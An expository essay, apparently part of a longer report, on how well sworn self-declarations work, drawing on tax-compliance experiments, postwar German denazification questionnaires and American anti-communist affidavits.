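Protestants in part of Bavaria owed their local church a small tax based on the income they declared, but the church had never enforced it. Nadja Dwenger and colleagues, in *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (2016), compared the payments with official income records and found that only about one person in five paid at least the amount due. Some of the others may have seen the tax as a voluntary donation. Even so, the honesty rates from die-roll experiments, where less is at stake, would have led the church to greatly overestimate compliance.

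### Oaths and signatures

If many people dislike lying, a well-designed form might make them more reluctant to do it. Nicolas Jacquemet and colleagues tested this in *Truth Telling Under Oath* (2019). They asked participants to sign a solemn promise to tell the truth, and then gave them chances to earn money by lying. Nobody faced a penalty for breaking the promise. The oath cut lying by half when the instructions reminded participants that a lie is a lie, and had a weaker effect when the wording was neutral. Participants under oath also took longer to decide.

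Jacquemet and other colleagues then studied who responds to an oath in *Who'll Stop Lying Under Oath?* (2020), where participants earned an income in the laboratory and declared it for tax. The oath worked only on people who would otherwise have hidden part of their income. Those who responded became fully honest, but the number of chronic liars did not fall. This is discouraging for a declaration of non-involvement, because a yes-or-no answer leaves no room for a partial lie.

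The wording of the oath also matters. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) tested 21 different oaths on 21,506 British and American participants in an online tax game. Ten raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no clear effect, and experts were poor at predicting which would work best. An agency should therefore test an oath before adding it to a form.

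In 2012, Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people lie less on a form if they sign it at the top, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. Their evidence included two laboratory experiments and a field experiment with a car insurer, whose customers had a reason to understate how far they drove. Customers who signed at the top appeared to report about 10% more miles. Several government agencies then moved the signature to the top of their forms.

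*Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty* (2020), by the original team and two new colleagues, did not reproduce the finding. It reported no effect in five similar experiments with 4,559 participants or in a direct replication with 1,235 more. In 2021, a post on the blog *Data Colada* showed that the insurance data had been fabricated. For example, the recorded mileages were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000, although far more people drive moderate distances than extreme ones. The journal retracted the 2012 paper that September.

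The failed replication concerns only the position of the signature. Everyone in that comparison signed somewhere, so the results do not show whether an agency could drop the signature altogether.

### One signature, many answers

An American taxpayer signs a return under penalty of perjury, and the signature covers every line. He risks the same penalties whether he deliberately leaves out $5,000 of wages or $5,000 of cash from weekend gardening. But the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gets a report of the wages from his employer and no report of the cash from anyone.

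The IRS estimates how much income people misreport according to how much of it others report.

| Type of income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| Others report it, and the payer withholds tax | 1% |
| Others report it, but nobody withholds tax | 6% |
| Others report little or none of it | 55% |

The top row overstates the effect of a record alone. A worker whose employer withholds tax has usually paid most of the bill before filling in the return, and may need to file honestly to get a refund. Nobody withholds tax on the income in the middle row, so the gap between 6% and 55% is a better guide to the effect of reporting by others.

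The IRS projected that individuals would underreport their 2022 income tax by $381 billion. Income with little or no outside reporting accounts for $179 billion of that, or 47%, according to *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, an analysis by the budget research group CRFB.

These percentages are old and approximate. The IRS bases its projections for 2022 largely on audits of returns for 2014 to 2016. Johnson points out in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the next update, due in autumn 2025, is late, and he calls for better estimates of what auditors miss. An auditor can easily compare a return with an employer's report but may never find cash that left no trace or money in an undeclared offshore account, so the IRS must estimate those amounts.

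The size of the penalty helps explain the pattern. An American who fraudulently evades $1,000 of tax owes the $1,000 plus a civil penalty of 75%, or $1,750 in all. By Kaminski and Nalepa's formula, someone who cared only about money would tell the truth only if he thought the chance of detection was at least 57%. The chance is well above that for wages, because a computer compares his return with his employer's report, but it is usually far below that for cash income, because the IRS audits fewer than 1% of individual returns each year.

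On that reasoning, people should report almost none of their cash income, yet the IRS estimates imply that they report about 45% of the income in the bottom row. Some overestimate the chance of an audit, and some fear prison, which the 75% figure does not include. Others need to declare enough income to get a mortgage. Some presumably dislike lying, but tax data alone cannot show how many.

### The Danish audits

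The American figures only compare different kinds of income, whereas *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment that changed the chance of a check. Working with the Danish tax authority, the researchers drew a stratified, representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and left the other half unaudited. Tax officials normally pick returns that look suspicious, so ordinary audits would exaggerate how common evasion is.

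Danes have little opportunity to lie about most of their income. The tax authority sends them a return already filled in with what employers, banks and pension funds have reported, and they correct it or add to it. To hide a salary, a taxpayer would have to change a figure the authority had supplied.

The auditors found that people had failed to declare only about 0.3% of the income that third parties reported, compared with around 40% of the income that no third party reported, such as most business profits. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most Danish income, but the total alone could be mistaken for an effect of honesty or penalties.

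The following year, the authority sent letters to randomly chosen people in both the audited and unaudited groups. Some letters said the authority would audit the recipient's next return, and others said it would audit half of the people in the recipient's group. Other taxpayers received no letter. Both the threat of an audit and an actual audit the year before led people to declare more self-reported income. Neither affected the income that third parties reported.

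The letters changed only how likely recipients thought an audit was, since the penalties stayed the same for everyone. Recipients had nothing to correct on income that an employer had already reported. On other income, some people who had been willing to sign a false return under the same penalties changed their answers when they expected an audit.

### Are self-employed people simply less honest?

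Self-employed people earn most of the income that has no outside record. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that they account for the largest share of the individual underreporting gap. But they may also differ from employees in ways unrelated to records. For example, people who like taking risks may be more likely both to start a business and to cheat. Business accounts are also complicated, so some of the misreporting is accidental.

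The Danish letters partly answer this objection. The authority chose recipients at random from employees and people on public benefits, so recipients were on average as honest and careful as those who got no letter. Many had some side income. The threat changed the side income they reported but not the wages, and that cannot come from differences between employees and business owners. Kleven and colleagues also found that sex, marital status and church membership explained little of the evasion compared with whether a person had self-reported income.

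The gap between 0.3% and 40% is a less reliable estimate of the effect of reporting, because nobody assigned people to their jobs at random. Someone who wants to evade tax can choose cash work to do so. If a government extended reporting to all such work, some of these people would start declaring honestly, and others would look for another way to hide their income.

Dina Pomeranz's *No Taxation without Information* (2015) reports experiments, run with Chile's tax authority, on more than 400,000 firms, some of which received letters announcing closer monitoring. Under value added tax, a firm that buys supplies wants a receipt so that it can deduct the tax it paid, and the receipt is evidence against the seller. A shopper has no such reason to ask for one. The letters had less effect on reported sales between firms, where receipts already discouraged cheating, than on sales to the public.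 Since all the declarants were firms, a difference in character between employees and business owners cannot explain the result.

A change to United States tax forms provided a further test. Until 1987, parents could claim a tax exemption for a child by giving little more than a name. The government then required a Social Security number, which it could check against its own register, for each dependent aged five or over. Taxpayers claimed about seven million fewer dependents that year, a drop of roughly a tenth.

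Some of the missing dependents were real children whose parents had not yet obtained a number, and others had previously been claimed by both of their divorced parents. The same reform raised the civil penalty for tax fraud, which might explain a little of the fall, but it also made each exemption worth more, which increased the temptation to invent a child.

*The Value of Honesty* (2013), Sara LaLumia and James Sallee's study of the episode, emphasises the taxpayers who did not cheat. Even without a record, most taxpayers before 1987 did not invent a child, although almost any of them could have done so with little risk. In this case, the record mainly changed the behaviour of a dishonest minority.

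### Warning people about the penalty

An agency that cannot build new records can still print a message on the form that mentions the penalty or the chance of a check, or appeals to the declarant's conscience. Gerlinde Fellner and colleagues compared such messages in *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field* (2013), using letters to some 50,000 Austrian households suspected of not paying the television licence fee. Any letter led more people to register. A legal threat that stressed a high risk of detection increased registration further, but appeals to morality and information about how many others paid did not.

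Armenak Antinyan and Zareh Asatryan pooled many such experiments in *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (2025) and found a less stark contrast. Moral messages raised compliance by about 1.4 percentage points on average, and messages about audits and penalties raised it by more. Many of the trials studied late payment of a known bill, which involves no false statement, so they are only indirect evidence about lying.

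Most letters from tax authorities about truthful declaration mention audits and penalties together, so it is hard to tell which of them people fear. Marcelo Bergolo and colleagues separated the two in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2023). Working with Uruguay's tax authority, they wrote to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms and randomly varied the audit probability and penalty rate quoted in the letters. All the figures were real estimates from the authority's data. Firms whose letters mentioned audits paid more tax than firms that received an ordinary letter. But firms quoted a higher penalty rate or audit probability did not pay noticeably more than firms quoted a lower one.

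Bergolo and colleagues concluded that the mention of an audit frightened owners, who then largely ignored the numbers. If so, an agency gains by reminding declarants that it checks, but gains little by advertising a doubled penalty. The result also fits poorly with the threshold formula, in which both numbers matter, and better with the idea that people have only a vague sense of the risk than that they calculate it. However, the experiment used fairly small differences in penalties, and owners might respond to the prospect of prison or the loss of a licence.

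A warning can also backfire. In the 1990s, Joel Slemrod and colleagues worked with the state of Minnesota, which wrote to a random group of taxpayers to say it would closely examine their next returns. People on low and middle incomes then declared more than similar people who had received no letter, but those on high incomes declared less. The researchers suggested that wealthy people and their advisers see an audit as a negotiation and start with a low offer. If so, a check deters them only if it can establish the true figure.

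### Answers that the record does not cover

Even good records improve only the answers that can be checked against them. *Dodging the Taxman* (2017), by Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal, examines firms in Ecuador. The tax authority had compared firms' past returns with information from their customers and other sources, and it wrote to some firms to say that they appeared to have understated their revenue. Firms that filed corrected returns declared more revenue, and if the letter gave the authority's figure, they matched it.

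The firms also raised their declared costs, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue they declared. Tax is due on revenue minus costs, so the government collected very little more. The tax authority had good information on the firms' sales but poor information on their spending. Some of the added costs may have been genuine expenses that firms had left out earlier to keep their returns consistent, but genuine expenses are unlikely to have so nearly cancelled the new revenue in firm after firm. An official who checked only revenue would have thought the corrected returns were honest.

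## What happened when Germans had to declare their Nazi past under penalty?

After the Second World War, the occupying powers wanted to keep active Nazis out of German public office and other influential jobs. About 8.5 million people in a population of 70 million had belonged to the Nazi Party, according to *Denazification*, an overview by the AlliiertenMuseum in Berlin. Millions more had belonged to an affiliated organisation. The Allies could not investigate them all, so they made people report on themselves and checked what they could against captured records. In the American zone, where this went furthest, the authorities used two different forms.

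### The Fragebogen and the Meldebogen

Anyone who wanted to take or keep a responsible post in public service or a leading private firm had to complete the longer form, the Fragebogen ("questionnaire"), for screening. The historian Mikkel Dack recounts in *Everyday Denazification in Postwar Germany* (2023) that American and British civilians drafted it for the Allied command in the spring of 1944. The original had 78 questions, and the American version of May 1945 had 131 over six pages.

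Much of the form was a chart listing the Nazi party, the SS and dozens of other organisations. German History in Documents and Images' *Excerpts from Ernst von Salomon's Answers to the 131 Questions* reproduces it from a bestselling 1951 satire. For each organisation, respondents wrote "yes" or "no", then the dates they joined and left, their membership number and their highest office. A warning at the top and a declaration above the signature stated that omissions and false or incomplete statements were offences against the military government and would be prosecuted. According to Dack, offenders would face a military tribunal. The respondent's immediate superior also had to certify that the answers were true as far as he knew, apart from any exceptions he listed.

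Taken literally, the warning threatened punishment for honest lapses of memory as well as for lies. Question 118 asked for every public speech the respondent had given in the past 24 years, including its subject, date and audience. When a member of the British parliament asked in November 1947 whether people answered it accurately, the minister Christopher Mayhew conceded that not everyone could have, and said he dreaded to think how many speeches he had made himself (Hansard, 1947). He still thought the answers had helped officials to tell active Nazis from nominal party members.

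The shorter form, the Meldebogen ("registration form"), came with the Law for Liberation from National Socialism and Militarism of 5 March 1946, which the German states in the American zone enacted. Everyone over 18 living in the zone had to register and give their political history. About 13 million people had registered by the end of May 1948, according to OMGUS's *Denazification (Cumulative Review)* (1948), a report by the American military government. Each person's identity card then showed their status under the law.

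Universal registration closed a gap in the job screening. A former Nazi could avoid filling in a Fragebogen by working as an ordinary labourer, so those with the most to hide could avoid declaring their past. The gap remained in the British zone, which had no compulsory registration. By the end of May 1947, panels there had examined 1,836,467 people and removed or excluded 324,603 of them, about 18%, according to Mayhew's written answer to parliament (Hansard, 1947). Those figures don't include anyone who never applied.

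### From the form to a verdict

Until June 1946, American units called Special Branches evaluated the Fragebogen questionnaires. An employer or applicant had to obtain clearance before the job could legally begin. Officers compared the answers with captured files, newspapers and intelligence reports, and put the person in one of five categories, from "mandatory removal" to "evidence of anti-Nazi activity". Their decision was final unless the hiring agency appealed. From September 1945, Law No. 8 extended the purge to the whole economy. It made employers criminally liable if they kept Nazis in jobs above ordinary labour, and created German review boards to hear appeals at the lower levels.

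Under a directive of July 1945, officers had to remove party members who had joined before 1 May 1937, whom they treated as active Nazis. They could choose to keep those who had joined later, whom they treated as nominal Nazis. An earlier directive had set the cutoff at 1 January 1933.

German authorities took over in June 1946 and worked mainly from the Meldebogen. A public prosecutor first used these forms to identify the people whom the law covered. It covered party members and officials, as well as members of Nazi formations other than the two youth organisations. They could work only as labourers until a local tribunal, the Spruchkammer, ruled in their favour. The prosecutor had to charge each of them according to a list of offices and memberships, regardless of other evidence. The tribunal then heard the case and classified the person as a major offender, offender, lesser offender,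 follower or exonerated. Penalties ranged from fines to forced retirement and confinement in a labour camp, and appellate courts could review the decision.

Tribunals confirmed nearly all the charges against people whom prosecutors had ranked as followers, but usually moved those charged in a more serious category into a milder one. OMGUS gives the results for the 59,392 people charged as "offenders", the second most serious group, whose cases were finished by the end of March 1947.

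| Outcome for people charged as offenders | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Major offender | 54 | 0.1% |
| Offender | 4,268 | 7.2% |
| Lesser offender | 14,402 | 24.2% |
| Follower | 29,761 | 50.1% |
| Exonerated | 1,989 | 3.3% |
| Case ended by an amnesty | 8,578 | 14.4% |
| Case ended for another reason | 340 | 0.6% |

The prosecutor had charged these people on the basis of their memberships, so they had not escaped by hiding them. They argued before the tribunal about what the memberships meant.

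### What the party's card file could prove

The best independent record was the Nazi Party's membership file, which was nearly destroyed. In mid-April 1945, as American troops approached Munich, party leaders sent the cards to a local paper mill for pulping. The mill's manager, Hanns Huber, stalled and later told the Americans what he had, but they did not immediately recognize its importance. The cards did not reach Berlin until around New Year 1946, when they joined SS files and other personnel records in the Berlin Document Center. More than 30% of the file is thought to be missing, according to Hollmann in *Das Zeugnis der Quellen*.

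By March 1946, the Americans had received almost 1.4 million completed Fragebogen, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Preparing for Denazification Hearings [Spruchkammerverfahren] in Nuremberg (February 1, 1947)*. In 1945, therefore, officers must have judged many forms using local records and whatever else they had. A former member who had heard about the order to pulp the cards might have thought exposure very unlikely, but if he lied, he could be exposed even without his card. Colleagues and neighbours often knew who had joined the party, and Dack finds that the questionnaire encouraged Germans to denounce one another, which many were already doing.

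A surviving card is strong evidence that the person named on it knew he had joined. Since the 1990s, many Germans whose cards came to light have said that a teacher or Hitler Youth leader enrolled them as part of a group, without their knowledge. The political scientist Jürgen Falter, whose team sampled more than 50,000 cards, rejects this in Seeler's interview *Es gab keinen Zwang, in die NSDAP einzutreten* (2026). He says applicants had to sign a form themselves and became members only when the local branch handed them a card. Hollmann adds that archival sources have not confirmed a single case of people being enrolled as a group without knowing it.

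The dates on the cards are less dependable. The party gave everyone who joined in the rush of spring 1933 the same official date, 1 May 1933, although it was still processing their applications in 1936. A respondent who honestly remembered a different date could therefore appear to have lied.

A membership card could not show what a member believed or did. Falter's grandfather, a schoolteacher, was a well-known opponent of the Nazis and temporarily lost his post in 1933. He joined the party in 1940, after the mayor had twice threatened him with dismissal. An official who saw only his card could not have distinguished him from an enthusiast who joined the same year. Someone who had informed on his neighbours but never joined anything could truthfully write "no" on every line of the chart.

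The Americans could check when someone had joined the party, and they used the date to infer roughly whether that person had been a convinced Nazi. Falter thinks it safe to assume that people who joined before 1933 did so out of conviction, whereas many of the 1.7 million who joined in the spring of 1933 hoped for some professional advantage. Under the 1937 cut-off, the Americans classed both groups as active Nazis. They correctly classed Falter's grandfather as a nominal member, but they would have classed a fanatic who turned 18 in 1940 the same way.

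### How many people did the forms identify?

By 31 May 1946, the Special Branches had reported 1,521,832 findings. They had ruled out employment in 16% and advised against it in another 7%. In 26%, they found some Nazi involvement but made no objection. They found no evidence of Nazi activity in 51%, and evidence of opposition to the Nazis in 0.4%. Each finding concerned a person's fitness for a particular job and drew on other evidence as well as the form.

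The Meldebogen covered far more people. Most of the figures below come from the West German interior ministry's count for the American zone as of August 1949, in German History in Documents and Images' *Analysis of Denazification Categories in the Western Occupation Zones (1949-1950)*.

| Group in the American zone | Number |
|---|---|
| Adults who had to register | about 13.4 million |
| People the law affected | 3,623,112 |
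| Adults free of further proceedings after registering | about 9.8 million |
| People who received an amnesty | 2,504,686 |
| Cases that tribunals handled | 950,126 |
| Major offenders and offenders | 2.5% of those closely examined |

The third row is the first minus the second. The amnesty and tribunal figures may overlap, because tribunals also ended some cases under the amnesties. If "closely examined" refers to the tribunal cases, the last row represents about 24,000 people. AlliiertenMuseum gives a lower share, 1.4%, for everyone who underwent denazification. The ministry called its own statistics inadequate, partly because the British figures leave out the two most serious groups. The zones also collected their data differently, which makes comparisons between them unreliable.

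The authorities granted amnesties largely because they could not hold so many trials. At the end of March 1947, there were more than 3.5 million cases to try, and tribunals were completing about 32,000 a month. OMGUS calculated that the work would take eight and a half years at that rate. An amnesty in August 1946 had covered people born after 1 January 1919, and another that December covered people with low incomes or serious disabilities. Both applied only to people who would have ranked as followers at worst. Ordinary members who wanted their jobs back pressed the tribunals to hear them first. The most heavily implicated expected severe penalties and kept quiet, and their cases moved slowly.

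Prosecutors sorted people by their registration forms and found that the law covered 27% of the zone's adults, which they could not have found if nearly all former Nazis had denied their memberships. Millions of people must have disclosed something for which they could lose their jobs. The threat of punishment may have persuaded some of them, but others probably assumed that the authorities already knew or that a neighbour would report them.

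### How many forms were false?

These totals do not show how many of the 9.8 million apparently clean forms were false. Suppose that all the innocent answered truthfully and 400,000 people concealed a membership that the law covered. Then about 90% of those with such a membership admitted it, and a clean form had a likelihood ratio of 10. If 3.6 million concealed one, the admission rate was only 50%, the ratio was 2, and more than a third of the clean forms were false. The registration totals would be the same in both cases. National figures for party membership cannot establish how many forms were false, because the law also covered other organisations and party members were unevenly distributed across the zones.

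With 3.5 million cases waiting for trial, officials had little time to investigate people who did not appear to be implicated, so counting prosecutions would miss most of the lies. A researcher could learn more by drawing a random sample of forms that deny party membership and looking for the respondents' membership cards. For example, if 70 out of 1,000 respondents had a surviving card, and 30% of the cards had been lost at random, about 100 had concealed their membership. The estimate would be too low if liars' cards were more likely to be missing than other members' cards, and it would not cover the other organisations on the chart.

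Such a study has become easier. Most Fragebogen in German, American, British and French collections have been open to researchers since 2015, though privacy laws still protect them. In March 2026, the U.S. National Archives announced that it had put its microfilm copy of the membership cards online, and German newspapers soon made the images searchable. Dack read thousands of completed forms for his book but did not analyze them statistically because he was more interested in what people wrote in the attached documents.

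Later revelations about famous people are a poor substitute for a sample of declarations. Hollmann reports that checks of the card file between 1995 and 2002, made for a biographical dictionary of scholars of German, found many party members who had never mentioned their membership. Some may have lied to the occupation authorities, but others may have admitted their membership on an official form in 1946 and then kept it from their students for the next fifty years.

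### From false answers to favourable stories

Former party members could admit to joining and still mislead the authorities. The Allies let them attach a life history and other documents to the Fragebogen, and the attachments came to millions of pages. A man who had written "yes" beside the party's name could use them to claim that he had joined to save his job, or had quietly helped people the regime persecuted.

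In the early job screening, anyone who admitted joining the Nazi Party before May 1937 had to be removed from his job, and no explanation could change his category. A tribunal, however, could classify a former member as a follower even if he had been charged as an offender, so a good explanation could help him greatly. Lying about membership had also become riskier by then, because officials could check the party's card file in Berlin. Both changes gave former members reason to admit what officials could look up and put their effort into the rest of their account.

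The threat of punishment did little to deter false explanations of why people had joined the Nazi Party. A convinced Nazi and a frightened schoolteacher could both write that they had joined under pressure. To convict either of lying, a prosecutor would have had to prove what that person was thinking when they joined, which the party's membership card file didn't show.

The form's questions also shaped what people discussed, because they covered some topics and left others out. Seidel, in an essay on the stories Germans told during denazification, points out that the form used mainly closed questions, many needing only a "yes" or "no", to keep the process workable. Someone who wrote a page explaining his membership of the party's welfare organisation was answering what the authorities had asked, and did not need to mention a Jewish colleague whose post he had taken.

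Many people also produced testimonials from friends, neighbours or others who vouched for them. Germans called the papers that cleared someone "Persil certificates", after a laundry detergent. The AlliiertenMuseum says testimonials did much to get the great majority classed as "followers", because incriminating documents were often hard to find.

Testimonials were not always easy to get. Kraus (2022), reviewing historian Hanne Leßau's book on denazification files, describes long and complicated negotiations over some of them. The people asked for testimonials were mostly acquaintances, and they repeatedly stressed their independence. If some refused to vouch for someone they thought guilty, a testimonial carried at least a little information.

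Much of that information was lost because former Nazis chose whom to ask and the tribunals did not see the refusals. Suppose any given acquaintance would vouch for an innocent person 80% of the time and for a guilty one 30% of the time. A letter from an acquaintance the tribunal picked would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7. But if each person could ask ten acquaintances, who decided independently, and submit one favourable letter, 97% of the guilty and practically all of the innocent would obtain one. The ratio would fall to 1.03. A tribunal would have learned more by choosing the witnesses itself or by asking how many people had declined.

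### Failure and revision

Historians have mostly judged denazification a failure. Leßau notes in *Die Praxis der Entnazifizierung* that they rarely agree so widely, and that people at the time had already reached the same verdict. Lutz Niethammer's influential 1972 study of Bavaria measured success by how many former Nazis permanently lost their positions of influence, and by that standard the results were poor. A West German law of May 1951 let officials dismissed in 1945 return to the civil service if tribunals had ranked them as followers or lesser offenders.

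But a former Nazi's return to office does not show that he had deceived anyone. A tribunal that classified a man as a follower usually knew that he had been a party member, and the parliament that let him return knew it too. Both chose to be lenient. The evidence of failure is more relevant to answers about a person's conduct, which tribunals often had to judge from little more than his own account and letters from people he had picked.

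Dack accepts that the Fragebogen was inadequate for judging individuals but argues that it disrupted the careers of many former Nazis and helped to discredit Nazism. To keep their jobs, millions of people had to explain why they had never really supported the regime. Dack's *Purging Nazism from German Society* (2023) allows that their answers "may have been contrived" but describes completing the form as a serious psychological commitment, through which Germans wrote Nazism out of their own life stories.

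How much the form contributed to that change is hard to know, because Germans had also lost a catastrophic war and the Allies had banned the Nazi Party. Dack relies on what people wrote during their screening, when they had a strong incentive to sound like opponents of the regime. Someone who had changed his mind and someone who was pretending could have written the same things.

Even if Dack is right about the effect, it did not help an official in 1946 decide whether to appoint a particular judge or headmaster. If writing the statement led a former enthusiast to believe that he had always had doubts, his account became more sincere but no more accurate. The official could trust the chart of memberships more, particularly if he had found the applicant's party card. If he found no card, he could not be sure that the applicant had never joined, because some cards were lost in 1945.

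## What did American anti-communist affidavits and registers reveal?

In Germany, American officials could check many denials of party membership against the Nazi Party's card file. They had no such file for the Communist Party at home, which worked partly in secret, but Congress still passed two laws that relied on communists to identify themselves. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 required union officers such as Bryson to sign an affidavit denying that they were communists before their unions could use the National Labor Relations Board. The Internal Security Act of 1950 required communist organisations and their members to register with the government, which could use what they wrote to prosecute them. More than 100,000 union officers signed the Taft-Hartley affidavit, but no communist organisation registered.

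### An affidavit instead of an investigation

The House of Representatives first wanted to stop the Board from certifying any union with a communist officer. This would have required the Board to find out who was a communist, which Senator Taft warned could delay its cases indefinitely. Congress settled on a yearly affidavit, which Taft called "sufficient for the Board's purpose" (Greenwald, *Non-Communist Affidavits*, 1952). Each officer swore that he was not a member of the Communist Party or affiliated with it, did not believe in overthrowing the government by force, and did not support any organisation that did.

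In June 1951, 139,483 officers of 225 national and international unions and 15,678 locals had current affidavits on file, according to the NLRB's *Sixteenth Annual Report of the National Labor Relations Board* (1952). Another 9,999 locals, with 92,455 officers, had let their compliance lapse, and 24 national unions had incomplete filings. The lapsed and incomplete filings can't be counted as refusals, because unions also had to file financial data, and a local with no case before the Board had little reason to renew its papers.

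The Board did not investigate whether affidavits were true, but sent suspicious ones to the Justice Department. By March 1952 it had sent 55, about one for every 2,500 officers with a current affidavit. If 1% of the signers, about 1,400 people, were party members, and all 55 referrals concerned such people, a lying officer faced about a 4% chance of referral. Even if every referral had led to a conviction, the extra penalty for lying would have had to be about 24 times as bad for him as the consequences of telling the truth to deter him, by Kaminski and Nalepa's formula.

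The early referrals led to no convictions. The attorney general thought he could not prosecute the doubtful cases, and Greenwald said the criminal penalty was "a sham" during the law's first four years.

### True on the day of signing

A communist officer could sign the affidavit without lying, because it covered only his position on the day he signed. He could resign from the Party, sign, and go on as before. Greenwald describes an officer who resigned and then announced publicly that he still held communist doctrines and had a right to advocate them, yet appeared to be safe from a perjury charge. When the Board accepted an affidavit despite a public statement of this kind, Board member Gray protested that he could hardly imagine a "more open invitation to circumvention of the Act".

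Prosecutors later alleged that one union's officers planned to resign from the Communist Party in name only and then sign the affidavit. According to the government's case in vLex's *Dennis v. United States*, the union and the Party both opposed the affidavit until 1949, when they decided that the union needed the Board's services. If that is what happened, the officers signed because the union would lose too much if they refused, and their loyalties had not changed.

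The affidavit did not define "member," so whether a denial of membership was false depended on how the word was read. An officer who had handed in his card but still worked under the Party's direction could truthfully deny membership if "member" meant someone on the Party's books, but the same denial was a lie if it meant anyone who took the Party's direction.

In 1951, Attorney General McGrath proposed that officers swear they had not been members at any time in the previous twelve months, so that a communist would have to leave the Party a year before he could sign. Congress had already used the same period in the 1950 Act, which required communist organisations to list everyone who had been a member in the past year. But this change would not have caught someone who stayed out of the Party for a year and kept following its instructions.

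Unions could also work around the word "officer". Some renamed an office as an administrative position so that the person holding it could keep doing the same job without signing an affidavit. The NLRB at first accepted this, then changed its rules so that it could demand affidavits from people whose offices a union had left out of its constitution to avoid the law. In its report for fiscal 1954, the NLRB described its efforts against evasion as "almost uniformly unsuccessful" except in preventing the concealment of officers. Investigators could see who was running a union, but they had much less evidence of a person's private allegiance.

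Unions could also get some of the Board's help without an affidavit. The law did not require one from individual workers, so a member of a non-complying union could ask the Board to let him represent his colleagues. The Board tried to tell whether he was a front for the union, mainly by asking whether he had collected his colleagues' signatures in his own name or the union's.

### Officers who refused on principle

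Refusal to sign the affidavit did not reliably identify communists, because non-communists could refuse too. John L. Lewis, the miners' leader and a vice-president of the American Federation of Labor, refused although he was not a communist. The federation responded by abolishing the office of vice-president, but the former vice-presidents kept their seats on its executive.

In a resolution, the United Steelworkers' executive board repeated its opposition to communism and its objection "in principle" to the affidavit, according to a passage reproduced by Lone Dissent, an archive of Supreme Court material. The union's international officers signed anyway and kept challenging the law in court, while the officers of two locals did not sign.

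Formal resignations and principled refusals together weaken affidavits as evidence, as an invented group of 1,000 officers illustrates. Suppose 50 of them follow the Party's instructions. Of these, 40 resign from the Party on paper and sign the affidavit, and 10 refuse to sign. Of the other 950, 95 refuse on principle.

| | Follow the Party | Do not | Share who follow the Party |
|---|---|---|---|
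| All officers | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Signed | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| Refused | 10 | 95 | 9.5% |

If "member" means someone formally enrolled in the Party, every affidavit in this example is true. But officers independent of the Party are only about 1.1 times as likely to sign as those who follow it (a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.8). Refusal nearly doubles the chance that an officer follows the Party, but more than nine in ten officers who refuse do not follow it.

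The figures would look different if the Party's followers had been unwilling to resign even on paper. But a harsh penalty for perjury makes formal resignation more attractive, because an officer who resigns before signing the affidavit doesn't have to risk a direct lie.

### What prosecutors had to prove

To convict an officer of falsely denying membership, prosecutors had to show that he belonged to the Party on the day he signed. Greenwald thought the law's wording made this nearly impossible, because evidence from before the affidavit did not prove he was a member when he signed it, and later membership was hard to prove.

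The case of Clinton Jencks shows how hard it could be to establish whether an affidavit was false. Jencks was president of a local of the Mine, Mill and Smelter Workers and filed his affidavit on 28 April 1950, as Justice Brennan recounts. Prosecutors charged him on two counts. According to Judge Cameron, the first concerned his statement that he was not then a member of the Communist Party. The crucial testimony came from two people whom the FBI had paid to inform on the Party. A jury convicted Jencks, but one of the informers, Harvey Matusow, later swore that he had lied about Jencks.

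The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1957 because the trial judge had not let the defence see the two informers' reports to the FBI. The government had to hand over such reports or drop the prosecution. Without a membership file, it had to rely on people inside the Party, and calling them as witnesses meant exposing them and opening their earlier reports to challenge.

Asking about affiliation as well as membership made a conviction easier to get. Bryson's jury, for example, convicted him only over affiliation. But an honest signer may find it harder to say whether he is "affiliated" with a party than whether he has joined it. If he has worked beside communists in a strike, he may not know whether a jury would count that as affiliation. Vague wording in AI safety statements creates the same problem.

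Other convictions followed after 1952. Judge Simons records one in Ohio in January 1954. That year, a court also convicted Ben Gold, an officer of the fur workers' union, over an affidavit from August 1950 (U.S. Supreme Court, 1956). Judge Mercer dealt with the appeal of an officer convicted at two trials on the same charge. Judge Weick wrote about seven people whom a jury had convicted of conspiring to file false affidavits. With Jencks and Bryson, that makes at least 12 people convicted, though the Supreme Court later set aside the convictions of Gold and Jencks.

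This is a minimum, not a full count of the prosecutions, but it is tiny beside the number of signers.

### Who lost when an affidavit was false?

Because an officer's affidavit benefited his union, the Board tried to act against unions whose officers appeared to have lied. When some officers refused to tell a grand jury whether their affidavits were true, the Board ordered them to reaffirm them. It also announced that it would delay cases brought by unions whose officers were under indictment, and it tried to revoke the standing of unions that kept convicted officers.

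The federal courts rejected all three measures but left open whether the Board could act if a union's members had known that the affidavit was false. The Board tried this argument against the Mine, Mill and Smelter Workers, whose secretary-treasurer, Maurice Travis, had published a statement in the union newspaper when he first signed. The Board ordered a hearing on whether the statement had warned members that the affidavit was false. The U.S. Supreme Court ended the attempt in *Leedom v. International Union of Mine, Mill & Smelter Workers* (1956), holding that the criminal penalty was the only remedy for a false affidavit and that the Board could not withhold its services from the union.

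This meant that the officer risked prison for a lie that benefited the union. A Polish candidate who lied about the secret police could lose the office he had lied to get. An American union could keep its access to the Board even after a jury convicted its officer, so it had less reason to make sure he told the truth. However, taking that access away would have hurt thousands of members who had signed nothing and might not have known he was lying.

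### A register only for communists

President Truman vetoed the Internal Security Act in September 1950. In his veto message, he called compulsory registration "about as practical as requiring thieves to register with the sheriff" (Truman Library, 1950). He predicted that each case against an organisation would take the government two to four years, and that the organisation could then dissolve itself and start again under a new name. He also thought that the register would yield nothing the FBI did not already know, while public hearings would expose the FBI's sources.

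Congress overrode Truman's veto. The government called on the Communist Party and 24 other organisations to register, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *McCarran Internal Security Act of 1950* reports that none did. The delay was longer than Truman had predicted. The new Subversive Activities Control Board decided in 1953 that the Party had to register, and the Supreme Court did not uphold the order until 1961.

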